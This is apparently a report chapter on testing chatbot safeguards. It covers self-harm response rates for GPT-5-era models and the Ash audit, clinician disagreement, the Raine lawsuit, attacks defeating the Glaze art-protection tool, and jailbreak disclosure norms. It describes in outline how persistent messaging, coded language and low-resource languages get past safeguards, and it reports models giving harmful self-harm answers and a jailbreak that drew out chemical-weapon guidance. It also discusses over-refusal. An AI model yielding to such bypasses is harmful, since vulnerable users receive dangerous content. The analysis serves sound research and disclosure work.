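GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions about as often as ChatGPT did in 2024, and more than twice as often as its immediate predecessor, GPT-5. It directly answered very-high-risk questions 13.7% of the time, almost entirely because of one question that it answered directly 81% of the time. The comparison with 2024 is rough because people labelled the old responses and a language model labelled the new ones.

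Stamatis and colleagues write that Ash adjusted its directness to risk more appropriately than the GPT models. Ash was the most cautious on high-risk questions, but it answered very-low-risk questions less often than medium-risk ones, the opposite of what the clinicians' ratings call for. Ash may be right to avoid reciting suicide statistics to someone who came for support. If so, it loses points on the original test for a sensible choice, and scores on that test mean something different for each product.

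The same models did much worse on a third test, which used prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. On the self-harm prompts, 12% of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. A company that published only the result from Schoene and Canca's scripts could have reported a nearly perfect safeguard.

Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash that users had agreed to share. A language model flagged possible mentions of suicide or self-harm, and psychologists read the flagged conversations that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. They confirmed 80 misses. In 77 of them, Ash itself had offered crisis resources, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. Nobody read the conversations the language model had not flagged, so the true number of failures could be higher.

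One user invented a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. The classifier missed the later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot, Ash, recognised them and offered help. An attacker might use a code to evade a filter, much as people misspelled insults to get past Perspective. But this user had explained the code to Ash, so it would have been a mistake to treat it as evidence of hostile intent.

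The audit mainly measures whether the user received crisis resources. A conversation that contained both a hotline number and harmful information would pass, so interpreting the audit also requires tests of what else the chatbot provides.

### How far clinicians agree

OpenAI's own evaluation relies on detailed written guides, which the company calls taxonomies. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), these guides set out the features of sensitive conversations and the responses OpenAI does and doesn't want. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach.

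OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.35 million people a week, based on the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI cautions that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially.

Its main claim is that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80% across several mental health topics. It gives three measures for suicide and self-harm.

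| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real traffic | August 2025 version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer undesired responses |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired responses |
| Automated scores on difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | Desired responses up from 77% to 91% |

In the last row, undesired responses fell from 23% to 9%, a relative drop of about 61%, so the three results agree fairly well. But OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train the model and to judge it. If the taxonomies misdescribe what helps users, the model can improve on the test without serving them better. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on this. Their 52% reduction is also relative, though, so it would be the same whether undesired answers fell from 40% to about 19% or from 4% to about 2%.

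The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Whether that is good depends on how often they would agree by luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

(observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement).

If two clinicians each call half the responses desirable, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each calls 80% desirable, they would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. Disagreement between clinicians probably can't explain a halving of undesired answers by itself, but a difference of two or three points between models could easily depend on which clinicians did the rating.

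*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement on a finer scale. Three certified psychiatrists received the same instructions and rated 360 responses from four language models on eight factors. Their agreement on each factor ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm and highest on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

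Measures of agreement between raters can be low when all the responses are of similar quality, even if the raters nearly agree. That can't fully explain the low agreement here, because some raters were consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, but the study shows that competent experts can disagree for principled reasons.

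Averaging the ratings then makes the score depend on who is on the panel. Suppose, for illustration, that one chatbot gives a hotline number and ends the conversation, while another asks questions and keeps talking. A safety-first clinician rates the first 5 and the second 2, and an engagement-centred clinician reverses those ratings. If the panel has two safety-first clinicians and one engagement-centred one, the first chatbot wins by an average of 4 to 3. If it has one safety-first clinician and two engagement-centred ones, the second wins by the same margin. Adding raters would make each average more precise, but it wouldn't settle which mix of views is right.

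Clinicians agree much more on some questions than on others. In the audit of Ash, the psychologists agreed in 97% of the conversations they read on whether the user had mentioned suicide or self-harm and whether the chatbot had offered resources. A company can therefore report with some confidence how often its chatbot misses a disclosure. But a single score for how well the chatbot responded hides a choice between clinical philosophies, which separate ratings from each group of clinicians would reveal.

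### Long conversations

McBain used single questions, and Schoene and Canca used short scripts, neither of which resembles a conversation that continues for weeks. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. In October, it reported that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations.

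How reassuring the 95% figure is depends on what it counts. If it is the share of whole conversations that stay safe, one in 20 of these difficult cases still fails. If it is the share of individual responses that are safe, and failures are independent, a person who sends 20 such messages has a 64% chance of receiving at least one unsafe answer (1 - 0.95^20). Failures in one conversation are unlikely to be independent, but a person who keeps asking, without any strategy, can still expose a weakness that a single question would miss.

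OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with a related problem, where a request looks harmless until it is read with something the user said earlier, perhaps in a different conversation. A model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones.

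If the 50% is a relative increase in safe responses, the starting rate can't have been above about 67%, so the May test must have been harder than the October one or have measured something else. OpenAI also scored the summaries for factual accuracy, and they averaged 4.34 out of 5, so some may contain mistakes. A mistake could make ChatGPT treat someone as a suicide risk in a later conversation about something else. OpenAI's internal tests found no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats, but few of those users would have had summaries.

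### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety in designing ChatGPT, and that the chatbot gave their son harmful information while drawing him away from people who could support him. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes product liability and negligence claims for defective design and failure to warn. On this view, OpenAI owed him a product designed with his vulnerability in mind.

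The amended complaint also alleges intentional misconduct. TIME reports that OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm outright, and that the family's lawyer accuses the company of deliberately relaxing its safeguards to increase engagement. Clinicians might disagree about part of this change. Jafari and colleagues note that a person in crisis may find a flat refusal invalidating and may miss a referral to help. This supports continuing the conversation, but not providing the harmful information that the family alleges ChatGPT gave.

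OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 response, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it (Claims Journal, 2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which, according to Gizmodo, prohibit bypassing ChatGPT's safety measures. According to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, the filing attributed the harm partly to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use". OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

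The number of referrals is relevant, but like the audit of Ash, it doesn't show what else the chatbot provided. Under the circumvention argument, the user is the attacker. Security researchers would normally count a successful bypass as evidence about the safeguard, regardless of who was responsible for the bypass. OpenAI's rule against bypassing protections also suggests that it expected some people to try. Whether this use was legally foreseeable is a separate question for the court.

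OpenAI's position is somewhat persuasive if getting past the safeguard takes determination and skill, since no developer can prevent every evasion, but much less so if ordinary persistence is enough. Schoene and Canca got past the safeguards of some products they tested within two or three messages. Their tests can't show what happened in Raine's conversations, but they show that getting past a safeguard doesn't always take expertise or planning.

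The litigation has since grown. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that lawyers intended to file more. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a later suit by a mother who also blames the chatbot's design. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against the company. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta had settled in August.

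Whether a company regards the user as an attacker also affects what it does after a safeguard has blocked several messages. Suspending the account is a reasonable way to limit an attacker's attempts, but it could cut off a person in crisis from the referrals the chatbot was providing. OpenAI already notifies parents who have linked their account to a teenager's about some safety concerns, and in February 2026 it announced a feature that lets adults name someone to contact if they may need support.

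## Reporting a flaw in a safeguard and the dispute over Glaze

Before publishing their self-harm scripts, Schoene and Canca notified four of the companies whose chatbots they had tested. Security researchers have a formal version of this practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It developed for ordinary software, where a company can usually fix a flaw and send the fix to its users. Many AI safeguards cannot be fixed this way. One example is Glaze, a free tool that alters artworks so that image generators copy the artist's style less well.

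### From private report to publication

In the 1990s, people who found software flaws often announced them on email lists and in online magazines, according to Hall and colleagues. Full disclosure, which means telling the public everything at once, warns everyone affected, but attackers may exploit the flaw before anyone has a fix. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7 on widely exploited flaws, more than half of which attackers had used against victims within a day of disclosure.

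Coordinated disclosure adds a private stage. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the process from long experience, since the centre has coordinated reports of software flaws since it opened in 1988. In a simple case there are four steps:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product.
2. The vendor checks the report and works on a fix, and the two sides agree on a date for publication.
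3. The vendor releases the fix, and the people who run the product install it.
4. The researcher, the vendor or both publish the flaw, with advice for anyone still exposed.

If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that the centre checks the report and tries to reach the vendor, though it may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or the centre's staff are too busy. It normally plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt at contact, so a vendor can't postpone publication by staying silent. Lent and colleagues advise researchers to allow longer, between 60 and 90 days.

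Publishing a flaw is still useful after the vendor has fixed it. Hall and colleagues point out that publication informs everyone affected and shows other designers what to avoid. Security conferences regularly accept papers about attacks, but the field expects these papers to offer some remedy or insight beyond the attack.

The procedure assumes that someone is responsible for the product, a fix is possible and both sides can work to a deadline. Even in ordinary software, these conditions don't always hold. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists complications such as a flaw that affects several vendors with incompatible policies, or a vendor who suspects the finder of breaking its rules. Lent and colleagues discuss a harder, hypothetical case in which researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw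 would respect patients' right to know about a device in their own bodies, but it would frighten them without offering a repair.

AI adds difficulties of its own. Anyone can keep using a downloaded model after its developer has stopped maintaining it. A flaw may also come from the training data, and fixing it can then require expensive retraining rather than changing a few lines of code. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a huge collection of images that turned out to include child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but the models already trained on it remained, and each developer had to decide whether to retrain or accept the risk.

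### What Glaze's makers claimed

People can make an image generator mimic an artist's style by training it further on that artist's pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can take as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics processor. The researchers, at the University of Chicago, developed the Glaze tool with professional artists and surveyed more than 1,100 members of the art community. Of the artists surveyed, 97% expected mimicry to reduce some artists' job security. Of those who posted work online, 53% expected to post less or remove pictures, or had already done so.

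An image generator represents a picture as a set of numbers that describe its features, including its style. Glaze calculates changes to the pixels that are small enough to be hard to see but shift these numbers towards a different style. Glaze's website gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people but resembles a modern abstract painting to a model. A generator trained on enough of an artist's altered pictures learns the wrong style for that artist.

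Shan and colleagues measured Glaze's success mainly by asking artists whether the protection had worked. Artists judged that mimicry had failed in 4.6% of ratings when the art was unprotected and in 93.3% when Glaze was used at its standard strength. The rate stayed above 85% when the researchers tried countermeasures that a mimic might use, and it was 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected. More than 92% of artists were willing to post the altered pictures in place of the originals.

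Shan and colleagues also warn in the paper that a future countermeasure might overcome Glaze and expose art that people had already protected, and they say they repeatedly told users this. They released the tool in March 2023, and by June people had downloaded it more than 740,000 times.

### The ICLR study

Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), which they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who also worked on the adaptive attacks against language-model defences described earlier.

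Their threat model has two parties, an artist who posts protected pictures and a forger who downloads them. The forger can process the pictures and train a generator in any way, but all of the artist's pictures online are protected. That assumption favours the artist, since most artists had posted unprotected work before these tools existed.

The researchers tried four ways of getting around each tool, plus ordinary training with no attempt to get around it, which made 15 combinations. They tested each combination on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For every artist they trained the generator on 18 pictures and had it produce images for ten prompts. Crowdworkers then saw two images side by side, one from a generator trained on protected art and one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five people judged each pair, so for each question the success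 rate was

(judgments that preferred the image made from protected art) / (10 × 5).

The rate would be about 50% if the protection made no difference and close to zero if it worked perfectly. Crowdworkers judged image quality and resemblance to the artist's style in separate studies, and Hönig and colleagues averaged the results.

The most effective method had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). The similar rates answered an objection from Glaze's makers, who had said that an earlier attack had little effect on artists not already well represented in the generator's training data.

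Glaze did worse than its makers had reported, even when nobody tried to defeat it. With ordinary training, people preferred the image made from protected art to the one made from unprotected art 30% of the time. The makers' results imply a rate of at most 10%. In their test, imitations of protected art succeeded 6% of the time and imitations of unprotected art failed 4% of the time. A judge should prefer the imitation of protected art only if it succeeded or the other imitation failed, and the chance of that is at most 6% + 4%.

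Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap between the two studies' results to small differences between their training program and the one Glaze's makers used. If they are right, the protection was fragile, because an artist can't control which program a forger uses. But part of the gap may also come from how the studies measured success. Glaze's makers asked artists whether an imitation had succeeded, while Hönig and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two images was better.

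Hönig and colleagues also write that their best methods produced images that were, on average, indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art. A rate a little above 40% is close to that but falls short. They got a stronger result by choosing, for each prompt, whichever of the four methods the judges liked best and comparing its image with a single image made from unprotected art. A forger could make several images and keep the best, but the best of four images made from unprotected art would also tend to beat a single one. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem of unequal tries in comparisons of jailbreaks.

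Even without that result, the study is strong evidence against relying on the tools. Hönig and colleagues used only techniques that already existed when the tools came out, and they designed most of their methods to need little skill. The results also varied widely between artists. Protection seemed to work best for artists whose style the generator copied badly even without it, and the tools gave artists no way to check how vulnerable they were.

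Hönig and colleagues used crowdworkers as judges, although Shan and colleagues considered professional artists the only reliable ones. Hönig and colleagues agreed that an ideal study would recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help show the limits of protective tools. They also argue that ordinary people's opinions matter because ordinary people buy art. That is a good reason to use crowdworkers when the harm is lost income. But the makers of Glaze also describe mimicry as akin to identity theft, and for that harm the artist's own opinion seems the better measure.

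### The reply and the update

Hönig and colleagues told the tools' developers about their results before publishing. In a public reply, the Glaze team thanked them and confirmed some of the findings in its own tests, but objected that the attack often damaged the pictures, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work. Hönig and colleagues then shared their code, and the team added a note to its reply acknowledging that their version of the attack produced better images than the team's own. Sharing the code privately narrowed the factual disagreement without giving everyone the method.

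The main study tested version 1.1.1 of Glaze. Version 2.0 came out after the user study ended, and Hönig and colleagues found that it did not withstand their methods either. In response to the disclosure, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which it described as short-term adjustments ahead of a stronger update. The team said the new version gave better protection but the attack's effect still varied a good deal between styles. It supported this with sample images but gave no success rate, so nobody can compare version 2.1 directly with the 40% figure.

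Up to this point, the disclosure had gone much as CERT/CC would advise. The responsible party had received notice and produced an update. But the update could not protect pictures that artists had already posted.

### Why artworks already online can't be patched

Installing a software update replaces the faulty program, but Glaze's protection is part of each picture, so updating Glaze doesn't change pictures already posted. Although the artist can run a picture through version 2.1 and post it again, the older copy may survive in an internet archive or on the forger's disk.

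| Where the flaw is | Who can fix it | Whether the fix reaches existing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | The vendor | Yes, once users install the update |
| Chatbot on a company's servers | The company | Yes, for all its users |
| Downloadable AI model | The developer, in later versions | Only if users replace their copies |
| Protected artwork | The toolmaker, for pictures processed later | No |

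Hönig and colleagues describe this as an advantage for whoever moves second. The artist must choose a protection now, while the forger can wait years for a method that defeats it. In ordinary software the attacker also studies the defence first, but the defender can then change the product under attack.

Shan and colleagues expected that artists could offset their older pictures by adding protected ones. An artist with 100 pictures online who adds 25 protected ones in a year would have protected 20% of the total, close to the 25% at which most artists still judged Glaze successful. This assumes that a forger trains on a mixture of old and new work. But a forger who needs only about 20 pictures can choose them all from the old ones, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge for established artists. Some artists' old pictures may no longer reflect their current style, however. More than 81% of artists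 surveyed said that their style had changed over their career, and half of these were less concerned about the theft of an outdated style.

Publishing the flaw therefore carried a risk that no embargo could remove, because every picture protected with an older version stayed vulnerable. Keeping quiet would not have made those pictures safe, since anyone could have tried the same existing techniques, and it would have left artists unaware of the weakness when deciding what to post.

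### LightShed and the limits of secrecy

*LightShed*, by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, reported a further attack at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2025. The attack was tested on several protection schemes, including Glaze and NightShade, a related tool that alters images to try to corrupt any model trained on them. It detected 99.98% of the images that NightShade had altered and flagged none of the unaltered ones. These figures measure only detection, and only for NightShade, so they don't show how well the attack removes Glaze's protection. *LightShed* does report that the attack was effective against Glaze, and that one model could recognise images altered by different tools.

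An AI company that wanted to respect artists' wishes could use detection to leave their pictures out of its training data. Detection harms artists when a company or forger uses it to find protected pictures and remove the protection.

The University of Cambridge says that people had downloaded Glaze and NightShade almost nine million times in total. Foerster said that artists needed to know they were still at risk, and her colleague Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi called the work a chance to "co-evolve defenses". In 2026, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* reported that existing image-to-image models could overcome such protections.

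Both sides restrict access to their code. Glaze is free, but its makers do not publish its source code, in order "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". The LightShed team provides its code only by email request and only for research. Neither restriction is necessarily security by obscurity, which means relying on secrecy as the main protection. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that publishing code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws they find.

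Keeping Glaze's source code secret provided little protection. Hönig and colleagues could not obtain the code, so they ran the released Windows program. Artists need that program to protect their work, so attackers can get it too. Withholding the code also made independent checks harder, and artists would have benefited from those checks before relying on the tool. LightShed's restriction is easier to defend because other researchers can ask for the code and artists don't need it to understand the warning. The restriction may delay some forgers, but probably not a capable team that has read the paper.

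### Whether weak protection is better than none

In its reply, the Glaze team disagreed with what it called the study's key message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It compared Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The team argued that artists are losing work now while laws may take years, and that most artists understand that protecting their art is a continuing struggle.

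Hönig and colleagues had warned, more narrowly, that an insecure tool may persuade artists that it is safe to post their work, leaving them worse off than if they had no protection and were cautious. They also pointed out that the tools slightly spoil the published art. Whether the warning is right depends on what artists would do without the tool.

Suppose 100 people want to copy an artist's style. All of them succeed if she posts unprotected pictures, but if she uses the tool, 60 give up and only 40 succeed. The tool helps her if she would have posted the pictures anyway. But if without the tool she would have posted only a few small, low-quality samples, from which 20 people could have copied her style, trusting it doubles that number to 40.

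Both kinds of artist exist. More than 80% of those who commented in the makers' survey had already used watermarks or low-resolution images online, and about half of those who posted work expected to cut back. But 55% of the artists who expected to cut back thought this would significantly affect their careers. For them, staying visible to customers might be worth some extra copying. Neither the study nor the reply measured whether Glaze leads people to post more, which would help most to settle the argument.

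Glaze is only partly comparable to a virus scanner, because a forger who defeats it once can train a model and keep it. An updated scanner protects the whole computer from then on, and a spam filter that misses one message can still catch the next. Glaze also deters fewer people as attacks become easier, because someone who would never have invented an attack may be willing to run a finished program.

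The makers have the better case when artists must post their work anyway and know Glaze's limits, but Hönig and colleagues do when the tool would lead artists to post work they would otherwise hold back. It therefore matters a great deal how clearly users are told about new attacks. On Glaze's website, the makers state plainly that the tool is not a permanent solution and describe the 2024 attack, but their list of known attacks does not include LightShed.

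### What responsible-AI research borrowed

Researchers who study bias have adapted coordinated disclosure to their own findings. The Gender Shades audit found that commercial systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women especially often. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes how the auditors notified the companies before publication and examines what happened afterwards. Buolamwini's project page at MIT calls this a "coordinated bias disclosure study".

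*Actionable Auditing* retested the products of IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the three companies the audit had named. All three had released updates within seven months, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The timing suggests that the audit contributed, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the private notice and how much from the bad publicity.

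Security researchers tell the vendor about a flaw before publishing it, so that attackers don't learn of it before there is a fix. Publishing an error rate doesn't usually help anyone exploit the system, so delaying a finding of bias mainly gives the company time to check the result and start on a repair. Meanwhile, the people the system misjudges don't know about the problem and can't object. This is a reason to keep the private period short for findings of bias, even where a security researcher might reasonably wait 90 days.

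The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) has also published a report on bug bounties for algorithmic harms, which applies the lessons of security disclosure to discovering harms, reporting them and obtaining redress. Redress is an addition to security disclosure, where a vendor that repairs a flaw has usually done what the finder asked. It is needed because correcting a biased system does nothing for people the system has already treated unfairly.

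### What language research did not borrow

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking and defending language models, published in language-technology conferences and journals between 2019 and 2024. None reported coordinated disclosure, which is customary in security research. Forty-one did not discuss ethics, and 36% lacked usable code, either because the authors provided none or because the link was broken or led to an empty page.

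The zero is based only on what authors wrote, so some may have notified a company without mentioning it. Many of the papers also attacked older models such as BERT, or small ones the researchers had trained themselves, where a private warning would have achieved little. But researchers who tested newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't say whether they had given notice either. Lent and colleagues found a good example outside their sample, a 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues on stealing part of a commercial model, which reports that the researchers told OpenAI and waited for a response before publishing.

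The missing code is a more debatable fault. Lent and colleagues argue that attackers will take the time to rebuild a method from its description, while defenders are too busy, so withholding code mostly hurts defenders. This argument is convincing for an attack that a company can test for and block, but less so for one that has no fix, such as an attack on pictures already protected by Glaze. Lent and colleagues allow for such cases by advising researchers to release code "when appropriate" and otherwise to explain why not.

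Researchers also disagreed about what could go wrong. Some papers claimed that a defence could not be misused, while another warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it. The field's preference for large experiments also makes notifying companies hard, because a team can run an attack on dozens of models automatically but has to write to each developer and deal with the replies.

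Lent and colleagues also ask whether researchers need a community's consent to use its language in an attack, a question that security's rules don't cover. Security researchers generally expect to need permission to test someone else's servers, but not to test software running on their own computers. People who work on less widely used languages have developed a norm that speakers should have a say in how others use their language, particularly where outsiders have exploited or stigmatised those speakers.

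The two norms conflict when using a particular language gets around a safeguard. Earlier research showed that requests in languages with little training data could get past a model's safety features. A researcher can test this on a private computer and satisfy the security norm without speaking to anyone who uses the language. But its speakers may find that their language has become known as a tool for attacks. If the developer responds with a stricter filter for that language, more of their harmless requests will be refused.

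Waiting for consent is also risky, because attackers will not wait and speakers of a neglected language may already have the weakest protection. Only one paper in the sample dealt with what Lent and colleagues call a truly low-resource language, Tibetan, while 97% of the papers included English. Lent and colleagues recommend including more languages and working with the communities that speak them. It is hard to say who could consent on behalf of millions of speakers, so consultation is probably a more realistic standard than formal permission. A research team could at least ask some speakers which harms to test for and how to describe the results.

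### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers also need some assurance that they will not be punished for reporting a flaw. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain that AI companies' terms of service usually forbid the behaviour that a safety test requires, such as trying to produce hateful text. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

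They propose two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who research in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In the United States, such lawsuits could rely on laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copyright protections. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also promises not to penalise researchers' accounts and provides an independent way to approve research in advance or appeal against a suspension.

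The main objection is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, and that someone who kept a flaw secret to exploit it would not qualify. This test works better for lawsuits, which come after the event, than for suspensions, which a company may have to decide on within minutes. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal charges. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but this is a policy, not a law.

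In 2024 most safe harbours covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into other users' accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the new scope somewhat unclear.

### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

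The gap remained two years later, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026). They write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies often explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so existing safe harbours may not apply. Their account draws partly on their own experience with the companies. Both have found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. The table gives the position as they described it in August 2026.

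| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (weapons) | Bug bounty | Accepted applicants only; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI (weapons) | Bug bounty | Accepted applicants only; a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic (cyberattacks using Fable 5) | Open reporting programme | Anyone may report; no payment; publication once both sides agree on timing |
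| Google | Feedback button or legal form in the product | No assurance of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Outside its bounty programme |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | Jailbreaks excluded |

Coordinated disclosure gives a software vendor a limited period of secrecy in which to prepare a fix, but the secrecy agreements for the two weapons bounties, including Anthropic's, whose results appear in an earlier section, have no end date. A researcher who finds that one method works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. Companies have good reason to keep a weapons jailbreak secret while it still works, but less reason to forbid researchers to describe it in general terms once it has been fixed.

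Anthropic's cyber programme is much closer to the security model, and it explicitly lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the US government's action over Fable 5. Other companies may not answer reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a method that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could later help someone sue them. The motive is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains any particular failure to reply.

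Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both points fit the evidence on adaptive attacks. A company can often block a method it learns about, which is worthwhile, but another attacker may find a variation. A fix for a jailbreak is therefore less permanent than a fix for a software bug, and publishing even an outline of the old method may help someone look for the next one.

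Their proposal tries to allow for this. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected companies at any time. Companies would publish their standards for grading a jailbreak's severity, accept reports all year round and share data on attacks with one another. Companies now grade reports themselves, often by unpublished standards, even though a serious finding may embarrass them.

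In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and set a limited embargo. It would also pay researchers from a fund supported by the companies and publish figures on how long fixes take. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. Companies can still choose not to respond, and CERT/CC can decline reports it has no time for. But the tool gives researchers somewhere to send reports when a company has no suitable channel.

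The proposal deals with safeguards that let harmful material through. It offers no equivalent way to report that a filter blocks harmless messages in Chicano English, or that a model refuses to help people defend a computer network. Longpre and colleagues' safe harbour is broader because it would protect research into any undesirable behaviour, but it doesn't oblige the company to respond to what researchers report. For most false refusals, people can still only use the feedback button.

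## What conferences require and what they check

Much of the research on safeguards appears at conferences, where researchers have to satisfy reviewers to publish. Each conference sets out its rules in a yearly call for papers. Some rules concern the paper's claim, such as whether other people can get the code and repeat the tests. Others concern how the researchers conducted the study, or how the published work might affect society.

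The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Their rules on conduct have grown quickly since the early 2010s, but even USENIX Security's detailed rules for 2026 did not require developers to test a defence with an adaptive attack.

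### The 2026 rules at USENIX Security

USENIX, the association that runs the conference, included all three kinds of rule in its 2026 call.

| What the rule concerns | What authors had to provide | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | A threat model, for papers on the security of machine learning | None specific to this rule |
| The claim | Code, data and other artifacts at submission, or a reason for withholding them | Rejection without review if the paper doesn't discuss them |
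| Conduct | Private disclosure of any flaw before submission, or a convincing reason for delay | Possible rejection |
| Conduct and effects | An appendix on how the research and its publication may affect people | Rejection without review if missing, and possibly if inadequate |

The threat model had to describe the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack was. Asking about practicality partly answers the critics who want red teaming to concentrate on realistic attackers. But the rule covers only what authors write about the attacker, not how hard they must try to break a defence. A developer could describe an attacker who knows the whole design and then test the defence on a fixed list of old prompts, and it would be up to a reviewer to notice the mismatch.

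USENIX also required papers on robustness to involve a deliberate adversary. Work that mainly makes a model more tolerant of noisy data was out of scope, as was anything without a clear application to security or privacy. An audit of how often a filter blocks harmless messages in African American English has no attacker, so it might not qualify. The rule is reasonable for a security conference, but it means a paper can present a new filter there without being reviewed by anyone who specialises in the filter's other main failure, blocking harmless messages.

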